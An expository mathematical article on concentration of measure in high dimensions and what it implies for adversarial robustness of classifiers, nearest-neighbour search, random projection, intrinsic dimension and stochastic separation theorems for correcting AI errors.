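# Concentration of measure and the robustness, fragility and adaptivity of high-dimensional AI

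## What concentration of measure is, and what robustness means

Concentration of measure means that, for many common probability distributions in high dimensions, almost all of the probability lies in or close to any set that holds a fair share of it. Here "close" means a distance much smaller than the typical distance between two random points. The idea comes from geometry and probability theory, and it matters to machine learning because the inputs to a trained system are points in a space with very many dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so it is a point in a space with d = 3,072 dimensions. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, d is 150,528. A classifier divides the space into regions by assigning a label to every point.

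Mathematicians have drawn two different conclusions from this. Separation theorems use concentration to show that a plane can separate one point from millions of others, which makes individual errors easy to correct. Inevitability theorems use it to show that a classifier with a small error rate can have an error close to most of its inputs. Both start from the same few facts about distance and probability, but the inevitability theorems also depend on what counts as an error.

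### Expansion and the concentration function

Take a set of points, a distance between them and a probability distribution μ over them. Together these make a metric measure space. For a set A and a distance ε, the expansion A_ε contains A and every point within ε of A. The concentration function, in the form that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use, is

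$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A) \ge 1/2\}.$$

The quantity α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than ε away from a set holding at least half the probability. If α(ε) is 0.001, then at least 99.9% of the probability lies within ε of any such set.

The interesting question is what happens to α as d grows. A Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each d, whose concentration functions go to zero at every fixed positive ε. In a normal Lévy family they do so fast:

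$$\alpha_d(\varepsilon) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 \varepsilon^2 d},$$

with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on d. Hold the missing share fixed instead, and the bound gives a distance ε of order 1/√d. Going from 3,072 dimensions to 150,528 multiplies d by 49, so it divides that distance by seven.

### Length, equators and angles

Let X be a Gaussian vector whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length |X|² is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, pass from the squared length to the length in one line. Since (|X| + √d)² is at least d,

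$$\mathbb{E}(|X| - \sqrt{d})^2 \le \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}(|X|^2 - d)^2 = 2.$$

The length therefore differs from √d by at most about 1.4 in root mean square, in any dimension, while √d is 55 for the small image and 388 for the large one, so samples lie in a thin shell. Almost no sample falls near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has so little volume. The same result holds for non-Gaussian coordinates if they are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment, but with another constant in place of 2. For coordinates uniform on an interval, the constant is 4/5.

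The sphere has a similar oddity. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, derive it from almost nothing. Pick a point x at random on the sphere of radius 1. The squares of its coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/d. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a level a by its average divided by a, which gives P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(da). Setting a = 1/√d,

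$$P\left(|x_1| \ge d^{-1/4}\right) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With d = 3,072, at most 1.8% of the sphere has a first coordinate beyond 0.134 in either direction, so nearly all of it lies close to the equator x₁ = 0. Because the choice of axis was arbitrary, the same is true of any other equator.

Markov's inequality uses only an average and wastes a great deal. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, gives a short proof of a much sharper bound. Suppose |x₁| is at least t/√d. Then x₁² + x₂² is at least t²/d, so the other d − 2 coordinates have squared length at most 1 − t²/d. Those other coordinates, taken together, follow the uniform distribution on the solid unit ball in d − 2 dimensions (Archimedes knew the case of the ordinary sphere). A ball of radius r fills a fraction r^(d−2) of the unit ball. Hence

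$$P\left(|x_1| \ge \frac{t}{\sqrt d}\right) \le \left(1 - \frac{t^2}{d}\right)^{(d-2)/2} \le e \cdot e^{-t^2/2}.$$

At the same cut-off of 0.134, the bound drops from 1.8% to less than three in a trillion. A typical first coordinate has size around 1/√d, or 0.018.

The same inequality shows that two random directions in high dimensions are very likely to be nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the sphere so that one direction points along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other, so it is also around 1/√d. At d = 3,072, the chance that the angle differs from 90 degrees by more than 5.7 degrees is below one in a million. In the plane, that chance is about 94%.

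### From one equator to every set

An isoperimetric inequality, which is a lower bound on how much probability an expansion must hold, extends the bound from hemispheres to all sets. On the sphere, Paul Lévy's inequality states that among all sets with half the area, the hemisphere has the smallest expansion. Since the hemisphere's expansion already covers nearly the whole sphere, the expansion of any other such set does too. The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* states that, for d above 2 and distance measured along the surface, if A has at least half the area, then A_ε has at least 1 − ½e^(−dε²/2) of the area. However irregular the set is, most of the sphere lies near its boundary, which behaves as what Klartag calls a "non-linear equator".

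For the standard Gaussian distribution γ, half-spaces take over the role of hemispheres. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a single standard normal variable is at most a. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

$$\gamma(A_\varepsilon) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\gamma(A)) + \varepsilon\right).$$

For a set with 1% of the probability, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding the set by about 2.33 therefore covers at least half the probability, and expanding it by about 4.65 covers at least 99%. These distances are the same in every dimension d, while the typical length of a sample grows like √d.

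The inequality has a second form, about functions. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Let M be the median of f and let A be the set where f is at most M, which holds at least half the probability. Moving a distance t/L away from A can raise f by at most t, so f exceeds M + t only outside the expansion of A by t/L. Running the argument on both sides of the median gives

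$$P(|f(X) - M| > t) \le e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

A function of 150,528 Gaussian variables with L = 1 is thus constant to within a few units, even though it may depend on all of them. Length is one such function, so the thin shell is a special case. Conversely, if every function with L = 1 concentrates around its median, then every set with half the probability has a large expansion.

A neural network has a Lipschitz constant too. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector and applies a fixed function to every coordinate. Bastounis and colleagues bound the constant of the whole network by a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is the most the layer's matrix can stretch a vector, multiplied by the steepest slope of the function (1/4 for the widely used sigmoid). The bound is often loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction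 that the next one does. Engineers can lower the bound by keeping the weights small during training. According to the survey, this necessarily reduces accuracy in some settings.

Lévy's work, which Mahloujifar and colleagues trace to a 1951 book, concerned only the sphere. In the early 1970s Vitali Milman turned it into a general method, which he used, among other things, to give a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem on nearly round slices of convex bodies. In the same decade Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, and independently Christer Borell, derived the Gaussian inequality from the spherical one. Michel Talagrand's papers of the 1990s dealt with products of arbitrary distributions, where proofs cannot rely on symmetry, and Michel Ledoux's 2001 monograph collected the theory. It is now standard material for data scientists and appears in textbooks such as the second edition of Vershynin's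 *High-Dimensional Probability* (2026).

### Which distributions concentrate

The standard examples use different units, which causes some confusion. One theorem may require a change of size 1/√d and another a change of size √d, but the two changes can be equivalent. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the sizes differ because typical points are farther apart in some examples than in others.

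| Space | Distance | Typical distance between two random points | Expansion that takes half the probability to nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1 | Euclidean | √2 | of order 1/√d |
| Standard Gaussian | Euclidean | √(2d) | a constant |
| Cube with side 1 | Euclidean | √(d/6) | a constant |
| Strings of d random bits | number of differing bits | d/2 | of order √d |

In every row the expansion is smaller than the typical distance by a factor of about √d. Solid balls, rotations and random permutations also form normal Lévy families. So do product distributions, whose coordinates are independent, if distance is the number of coordinates that differ. In that case, Talagrand's bound shows that expanding a set S by b coordinates leaves at most e^(−b²/d)/μ(S) of the probability outside it, whatever the distributions of the individual coordinates.

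Distributions that do not concentrate are easy to construct. If half the probability lies in one cluster and half in another, expanding the first cluster by ε adds no probability until ε is large enough to reach the second. If one random number is copied into all d coordinates, the resulting d-dimensional vector varies only along a line, and its length varies as widely as the number does. Even when the length concentrates, the distribution may not. Suppose a point is placed at distance √d from the origin, in a random direction along a randomly chosen coordinate axis. Its length is always exactly √d, but the possible points are at least √(2d) apart, so expanding half of them by any smaller distance still captures only half the probability.

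Photographs may not form a concentrated space, because they come in clusters and their neighbouring pixels are correlated, and both features break concentration in the examples above. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave the question open for images. They remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not, which may be true of the spaces mathematicians find natural.

How far do these results reach beyond named examples? Much of the research has gone into log-concave distributions, whose density has the form e^(−V) with V convex. They include Gaussians, exponentials and the uniform distribution on any convex body. A log-concave distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations; rescaling brings any of them that fills the space into this form. The thin-shell conjecture was that the length of an isotropic log-concave vector stays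 within a constant of √d, in root mean square. The stronger KLS conjecture, which Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits posed in 1995, was that every function f with Lipschitz constant 1 concentrates:

$$P(|f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X)| \ge t) \le 2e^{-ct},$$

with one constant c for all dimensions and all such distributions.

Both are now theorems. Klartag and Lehec proved the thin-shell conjecture in July 2025. A survey from that December, *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025), still listed KLS as open. Work on KLS focused on bounding the Poincaré constant, the smallest number C for which the variance of a function is at most C times its mean squared slope. The 1995 bound grew in proportion to d, and by July 2026 Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$*, had reduced it to order √(log d). In October 2026 Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026),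 in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, removed the dependence on dimension. They credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas, and say the crucial step came from a criterion by Song and Zhang. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, reached the same result by another route, with an explicit constant of 25.

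With that constant, a function with L = 1 has a standard deviation of at most 5 in any dimension, compared with a typical vector length of 388 at d = 150,528. The tail bound e^(−ct) must be weaker than the Gaussian one because log-concave distributions include exponential ones. A data density with two separate humps is not log-concave, so the theorem can apply to at most one class of images at a time. Without the isotropic condition, the bound grows with the largest variance in any direction. If one number is copied into d coordinates, that variance is proportional to d, and the bound becomes useless.

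### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Bastounis and colleagues show a photograph of a peacock that a network labels correctly, and a copy, identical to the eye, that the same network labels a scorpion. "Gets it wrong" leaves room for interpretation, though. Write h for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use:

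- **Prediction change:** h(x′) differs from h(x). The true label plays no part.
- **Error region:** h(x′) differs from c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the changed input.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) differs from c(x), so the classifier fails to recover the label of the original.

These definitions all agree if the classifier is right about x and the change doesn't alter the true label. That is usually a safe assumption for invisible changes to photographs, but it can fail completely in abstract problems. For example, Bastounis and colleagues make the northern and southern hemispheres of the sphere the two classes, and consider the classifier that predicts the class from the sign of x₁. Almost every point is near the equator, so a small step across it changes the predicted label, and they count this as vulnerability. Nearly every point does have an adversarial example under the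 prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But the classifier is right about every point, including those just across the equator, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

Diochnos and colleagues found smaller gaps of this kind in a standard learning problem, rules that fire when certain features are all present. They recommend the error-region definition, because only that one guarantees a misclassified input. It also gives the simplest link to concentration. Let E be the error region, the set of inputs on which h and c disagree. The adversarial risk at distance ε is the probability that a random input has a point of E within ε, and that is

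$$\mathrm{Risk}_\varepsilon(h, c) = \mu(E_\varepsilon),$$

the probability of an expansion. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary error rate. Any lower bound on expansions is therefore a lower bound on adversarial risk. A related measure, robustness, is the average distance from a random input to E.

Researchers cannot use this formula directly in experiments, since nobody has the true label of every possible image. They assume that small changes preserve the label, which amounts to the corrupted-instance definition. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A better attack can only lower that share, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

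### How to measure a change

These definitions work with any distance, but three are most common. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ, no matter by how much. With pixel values between 0 and 1, adding 0.01 to every coordinate of a 224 by 224 RGB image is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞, 3.9 in ℓ2 and 150,528 in Hamming distance. Raising a single coordinate from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in all three.

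The choice of norm can change how fragile a classifier looks. A linear classifier, for example, computes a weighted sum w·x and checks its sign. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack moves the input along w and shifts the sum by ε times the Euclidean length of w. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, and the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If all d weights have size 1, the shifts are ε√d and εd. The ℓ∞ attack looks √d times stronger at the same ε only because an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a Euclidean step of up to ε√d.

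None of the three measures matches human eyesight very well. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change in all three, but a viewer will hardly notice. Bastounis and colleagues also describe attacks that are not meant to be invisible, such as printed stickers on objects and coloured spectacles that fool face recognition. These drastically alter only a small part of the image, so a guarantee for small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes does not cover them.

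## The curse and the blessing of dimensionality

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" covers several problems. As the dimension d grows, searching every region of a space takes exponentially longer, and learning an unknown function can take exponentially more examples. The distances from one point to all the others also become nearly equal. Concentration of measure causes only the last of these problems. It also has benefits, which mathematicians began to call the "blessing of dimensionality" in the late 1990s.

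### Grids and samples

Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to describe how much computation exhaustive search requires in high dimensions. The Queen's University lecture notes *The Curse of Dimensionality* place the phrase in the preface to a 1956 technical report. Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, retells Bellman's example, in which a grid with a spacing of 1/10 on the unit cube has 10¹⁰ points in 10 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20. For an image with d = 3,072, the number of possible combinations has 925 digits even with only two brightness levels per coordinate.

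Even when a function is known to be Lipschitz, a grid search needs on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations to find its minimum to within ε, and approximating or integrating the function takes as many. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* lists these among the problems with proven exponential lower bounds, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Convex optimisation is an exception because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm can follow the slope downhill and ignore most of the space.

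Statistical estimation has a similar problem. Suppose there are N noisy measurements of an unknown function f, scattered through the unit cube. A simple way to estimate f at a point is to average the measurements within some distance h. If f is Lipschitz, its variation inside that neighbourhood adds about h² to the squared error. The neighbourhood holds about Nh^d measurements, so the noise adds about 1/(Nh^d). A larger h averages out more noise but blurs f. The two contributions balance at h = N^(−1/(2+d)), which makes the squared error about N^(−2/(2+d)). If f has s derivatives, a more careful local fit replaces h² by h^(2s), and the squared error becomes of order

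$$N^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that this rate is the best possible. With s = 1 and d = 1, cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as much data. With d = 10 it takes a trillion times as much, which fits Donoho's remark that an accuracy of 0.1 can require trillions of samples. With d = 3,072, halving the squared error takes about 10⁴⁶³ times as much. Smoothness can compensate only if it grows with d. For the squared error to fall like 1/√N, f needs d/2 derivatives, or 1,536 for the small image.

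Convergence is this slow even without noise. *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems with adaptively chosen design* (Kohler, 2013) considers exact measurements at points the statistician chooses. The best possible average error after N measurements is then of order N^(−s/d). With s = 1 and d = 10, an error of about 0.1 takes about 10¹⁰ measurements, which is the size of Bellman's grid. The cube has too many separate regions, and a function known only to be smooth can behave differently in each.

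### Near and far neighbours

For two points drawn uniformly at random from the unit cube, the squared difference in one coordinate has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. Over d = 3,072 independent coordinates, the squared distance therefore has mean 512 and a standard deviation of about 11, and the distance is about 22.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Among a million data points, the nearest and farthest from a query point have squared distances of roughly 460 and 560, each nearly five standard deviations from the mean. The farthest is therefore only about 10% farther away than the nearest.

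In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for this loss of contrast. Let D be the distance from a query to a random data point. Contrast disappears if, for some fixed power p > 0,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^p)}{(\mathbb{E} D^p)^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty.$$

The distance D from a query to a data point concentrates if, for some fixed p > 0, the relative variance of D^p (its variance divided by its squared mean) tends to 0 as the dimension d grows. For any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest of N points is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest then tends to 1. The theorem keeps N fixed as d grows, and assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution and that the query is independent of them. By Chebyshev's inequality, a small relative variance puts each D^p close to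 its mean with high probability. Because N is fixed, all N values are close to the mean at once with high probability, including the smallest and the largest.

The contrast between distances can fall even when the coordinates are not independent. In one of the paper's examples, each coordinate equals half the previous one plus fresh noise drawn from a wider range each time. All the coordinates are correlated, yet in simulations the contrast fell almost exactly as it did for independent uniform coordinates. With a million uniform points, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance was around 10 million in one dimension and about 4 in 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues concluded that in as few as 10 dimensions, reading through every record in a database was often faster than using the elaborate indexes researchers had designed for finding neighbours.

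The theorem doesn't apply to clustered data if the query falls inside one of the clusters. Suppose the cluster centres have independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and the members of each cluster scatter around its centre with standard deviation 0.5 per coordinate. The squared distance between two points is then close to 0.5d if they share a cluster and 2.5d if they don't. With a fixed number of clusters, the probability that two points share a cluster stays the same as d grows, so the relative variance never goes to zero. Points in other clusters stay about 2.2 times as far away as points in the query's own cluster, however large d becomes. Within the cluster, contrast still vanishes, so the nearest point is no better an answer than the other members. If the query belongs to no cluster, all the clusters are about equally far from it.

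Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved conversely that if contrast vanishes, and the sample is large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values, the relative variance must go to zero. The condition is therefore close to an exact test of whether contrast vanishes. They applied it to data in which every feature is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus independent noise. Contrast survives if the total contribution of the factors grows at least as fast as d, but vanishes if the share of features that the factors influence shrinks towards zero as d grows.

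Real data can have much more contrast between near and far points than independent coordinates would, although less than two- or three-dimensional intuition suggests. Beyer and colleagues reduced colour histograms of about 13,500 images to 64 dimensions. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images were within three times the distance to the nearest one. For uniform points in 64 dimensions, that would be true of practically every query.

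A small relative difference in distance can still be reliable, so "meaningless" is also too strong a word for low contrast. For example, if two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have variance 1 in every coordinate and centres 28 apart, two points from the same class are typically 78 apart and two from different classes 83, a gap of only 6%. Yet the probability that a query is closer to a random member of the other class than to a random member of its own is below one in 10,000. Low contrast is harmful when the distances contain errors of a few per cent, or when the small differences don't reflect any class structure.

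### The blessing, and random projection

The mathematician Paul Kainen argued the opposite in 1997. He described a range of cases in which high dimension made computation easier, and suggested that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces was the reason, according to *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018). In such cases, he wrote, simple heuristics "can yield results which are almost surely optimal" (quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020). In 1993, Kainen and Věra Kůrková had shown that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. At d = 3,072, only 3,072 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a bound that Gorban and Tyukin give implies that two trillion random directions will, with 99% probability, all be within 12 degrees of perpendicular to each other.

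Donoho's lecture, which made the term widely known, named three blessings. The first is concentration of measure itself. The second is that formulas are often simpler in the limit of infinitely many dimensions than in a moderate number, and some of these limits are already accurate at d = 5. The third is that many high-dimensional data are samples of something continuous, such as a curve or an image. Sampling a curve more finely increases d, but neighbouring samples are nearly equal, so the underlying complexity hardly changes.

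Donoho illustrated the first blessing with the search for a few relevant variables among many irrelevant ones. An irrelevant variable can look relevant by chance, so the search needs a threshold high enough to exclude such variables. The largest of d independent standard normal variables averages less than √(2 ln d), which is 4.0 for d = 3,072 and 4.9 for d = 150,528. Searching 49 times as many variables therefore raises the threshold by less than a quarter.

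Random projection is a fuller example. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any N points can be mapped linearly into a space of about (ln N)/ε² dimensions, up to a constant factor, with every pairwise distance nearly preserved. The original dimension d doesn't appear in the bound at all. To build such a map, fill a matrix of k rows and d columns with independent standard normal numbers and divide it by √k. Multiplying a fixed vector v by this matrix gives k coordinates, and the new squared length divided by the old one is the average of k squared standard normal variables Z₁², …, Z_k². That average has mean 1, and

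$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Z_i^2 - 1\right| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-k(\varepsilon^2/4 - \varepsilon^3/6)}.$$

This bound applies to the difference between each pair of points. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails is at most N² times the exponential. The exponential shrinks so fast in k that k only has to grow like the logarithm of N. For a million images with d = 150,528, a projection to k = 4,000 dimensions has a probability above 99.9% of keeping all half a trillion squared distances within 20% of their original values. The choice of matrix does not depend on the images.

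### One inequality, two uses

The curse follows from the same inequality as the blessing. If the data are Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance between two random points is 2(Z₁² + … + Z_d²). Setting k = d in the inequality shows that almost all such distances are within a small percentage of each other. Concentration helps in random projection, where the points are fixed, the matrix is random, and the user wants each length to be close to its expected value. But neighbour search on random data relies on the differences between distances, which concentration makes small. Gorban and Tyukin call the curse and the blessing "two sides of the same coin" for this reason.

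The curse and the blessing can conflict in one application. Squared distances between uniform points in a cube with d = 150,528 vary by only about 0.3%, so a projection with errors of up to 20% scrambles the order of the neighbours. Keeping the order would require an ε so small that the number of dimensions given by the bound would exceed the original d. The same projection does no harm to the clusters described above, because their squared distances differ by a factor of five.

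Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin attribute both the curse and the blessing to concentration. That is right for neighbour contrast, but Bellman's grid involves only counting, not probability. The other curses share the grid's large demand for information. Bellman wrote, in a phrase they quote, that the difficulty of excessive dimension "arises from a demand for too much information". In integration, for example, the exponential lower bound applies to deterministic methods that must succeed on every Lipschitz function. If a small chance of failure is acceptable, averaging the function at N random points has a typical error of the function's standard deviation divided by √N, whatever the dimension d.

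### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is roughly the number of directions or degrees of freedom in which the data vary. Different estimators make this definition precise in different ways.

**Participation ratio.** Compute the covariance matrix of the data and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, which are the variances along the principal directions. The participation ratio is

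$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) equals m if m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For Gaussian data, it also determines the loss of contrast exactly, because the relative variance of the squared distance is 2/PR. One of Beyer and colleagues' examples has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Contrast vanishes in the limit, but very slowly, and at d = 3,072 the participation ratio is only 45. In one of Durrant and Kabán's simulations, the number of hidden factors grew with d, but contrast still did not vanish. The weights were random numbers between 0 and 3. If they were uniform on that range, a single direction carries about three-quarters of the variance, and the participation ratio stays near 1.8 however many factors there are.

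The **two-nearest-neighbours method** estimates the intrinsic dimension m from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant over that short range, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the m-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The chance that r₁/r₂ is below u is then u^m, so the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/m, and the estimate of m is the reciprocal of that average. This method can follow curved surfaces, which the participation ratio can't, but it needs close neighbours, and in high dimensions there are none. For a million Gaussian points with d = 3,072, the estimate would be near 400 by a rough calculation. Beyer and colleagues met a similar limit with a method that counts occupied grid cells. On two real data sets, halving each axis once put most points in cells of their own, so they could get no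 estimate.

**Separability.** This method estimates the dimension of a dataset from the share of its pairs of points that fail a test of Fisher separability. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin use the test to decide whether a simple plane cuts one point off from another. The method centres the data, rescales them to have equal variance in every principal direction, and scales each point to length 1. A pair fails if its inner product then exceeds a threshold α. On a uniform sphere with α = 0.8, the share of failing pairs is 10% in 3 dimensions, 0.16% in 10 and about 7 in a million in 20. The estimate is the dimension in which a uniform sphere has the same share of failing pairs as the data.

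The estimates can differ widely. One example is a closed curve in 3,072 dimensions whose coordinates are the cosines and sines of t, 2t, 3t and so on up to 1,536t, with t chosen at random. The data have one degree of freedom, but the variance is equal in all directions, so the participation ratio is 3,072. The two-neighbour estimate is 1 with a million points, and the separability estimate at α = 0.8 is about 13. In a small sample, nearly all pairs of points on the curve are about equally far apart, so neighbour contrast follows the participation ratio here. Beyer and colleagues make a similar point with the corners of a cube, a finite set whose fractal dimension is zero but whose contrast is worse than that of the whole cube.

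### Learning despite a large d

If the inputs lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space, a neighbourhood of radius h holds about Nh^m of the measurements, and the same balance as before gives a squared error of N^(−2s/(2s+m)). The method does not require the surface's location, because it uses only distances between nearby points. The relevant dimension is the local one, which the two-neighbour method is designed to estimate.

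Low intrinsic dimension is often not enough. At m = 10 and s = 1, reducing the squared error by a factor of 100 still takes a trillion times as much data. Structure in the function can help much more. If f is a sum of ten one-variable functions, each can be learned at the one-dimensional rate. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 then takes about 30,000 measurements instead of a trillion, or about 1,000 if f is linear. Image classifiers with 150,528 inputs learn useful rules from about a million photographs, so those rules must be far easier to learn than the hardest smooth functions of that many variables, although this doesn't show which kind of structure makes them easier.

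The same correction applies to any argument that uses d as a measure of concentration. On a sphere of radius 1, Lévy's inequality guarantees that expanding a set with half the area by a distance of 3.5/√d covers 99.9% of the sphere. At d = 3,072 that distance is 0.063, less than 5% of the typical distance between two points. If the data fill only a 30-dimensional sphere inside that space, the distance is 0.64, or about 45% of the typical one, and a change that large to an image would be easy to see. Stochastic separation theorems also weaken, because the number of points they can handle is exponential in the effective dimension. That dimension has to be measured for the classes a trained network deals with.

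Replacing d with the smaller intrinsic dimension weakens the bound but does not make a classifier safe, because the bound covers only errors on the surface where the data lie. An attacker can also leave that surface, and with 30 intrinsic dimensions there are 3,042 other directions to move in. The data distribution puts no probability off the surface, so isoperimetry on the surface does not constrain how the classifier behaves away from it.

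## Separating one point from millions of others

In a large random sample from an ordinary three-dimensional ball, nearly every point has others on all sides, so no plane can separate it from the rest. In high dimensions the opposite happens. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, considered N independent random points from a suitable distribution and proved that if

$$N < a e^{bd},$$

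then, with probability above 1 − δ, every one of the points has a plane that separates it from all the others. The positive constants a and b depend on the distribution and on δ, but not on d. They proved this for uniform distributions on a ball and for distributions with independent, bounded coordinates. Their aim was to repair single errors of a trained system by adding a small classifier, called a corrector, without retraining the system.

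### The Fisher test

A plane can separate a point from a finite set exactly when the point lies outside the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the set. Finding such a plane usually takes an iterative search. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) says that support vector machines, a standard method, take between N² and N³ operations in practice. Stochastic separation theorems need no search, because they use one explicit plane.

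Once the data have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, Fisher's linear discriminant, a rule from 1936 for telling two classes apart, uses a plane perpendicular to the line between the class means. If one class is a single point x and the other is the rest of the data, with its mean near the origin, that plane is perpendicular to x. Write ⟨x, y⟩ for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The point x is Fisher separable from y if

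$$\langle x, y\rangle < \langle x, x\rangle,$$

which means that y lies on the origin's side of the plane through x. The test is not symmetric. If y is half of x, then x passes against y, but y fails against x. A set of N points therefore involves N(N − 1) tests, one for each ordered pair.

If x passes the test against every other point, a plane separates x from them, but such a plane may also exist when x fails. A stricter test replaces ⟨x, x⟩ with α⟨x, x⟩, where the threshold α is below 1, so that passing it guarantees a gap between x and the other points.

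### The proof for a ball

Suppose all the points lie in the unit ball. Fix y and ask which points x fail against it. They are those with |x|² ≤ ⟨x, y⟩, and completing the square turns this into

$$\left|x - \frac{y}{2}\right|^2 \le \frac{|y|^2}{4}.$$

The failing points fill a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to y. Since |y| is at most 1, its radius is at most 1/2, and its volume is at most 2^(−d) of the unit ball's. If x is uniform on the unit ball, it therefore fails against y with probability at most 2^(−d). Adding this up over all ordered pairs gives

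$$P(\text{any failure}) \le N(N-1)\,2^{-d}.$$

With d = 50 and N = 3 million, the right-hand side is below 0.008. Bastounis and colleagues describe the same example by saying that, with probability over 0.99, all 3 million points are corners of their convex hull.

The bound for one pair requires only x to be random. So for any N points chosen in advance, however they are arranged in the ball, the probability that a random x fails the test against at least one of them is at most N·2^(−d).

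If y is random too, it usually lies slightly inside the sphere, and the failing ball is slightly smaller. Its share of the volume is |y|^d/2^d, and |y|^d averages exactly 1/2, so one ordered pair fails with probability exactly 2^(−(d+1)). Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, turned such exact values into exact limits on N. If one ordered pair fails with probability f, the expected number of failing pairs is N(N − 1)f, and this is below δ if and only if

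$$N < \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{\delta}{f}}.$$

The limit is optimal for the expected number of failures. The chance of any failure is at most that number and may be smaller. Controlling the expected number also rules out failures that are rare but come in enormous batches.

The table shows the largest N that keeps the expected number of failing pairs, and so the chance of any failure, below 1%. The ball and Gaussian columns use exact values of f. The cube column uses an upper bound on f of 1.594^(−d). *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-Dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) attributes this bound to earlier work by Grechuk. An entry of 1 means the calculation doesn't guarantee a failure chance below 1% even for two points.

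| d | Uniform on a ball | Uniform on a cube | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4.7 million | 11,600 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 160 trillion | 1.3 billion | 14 million |

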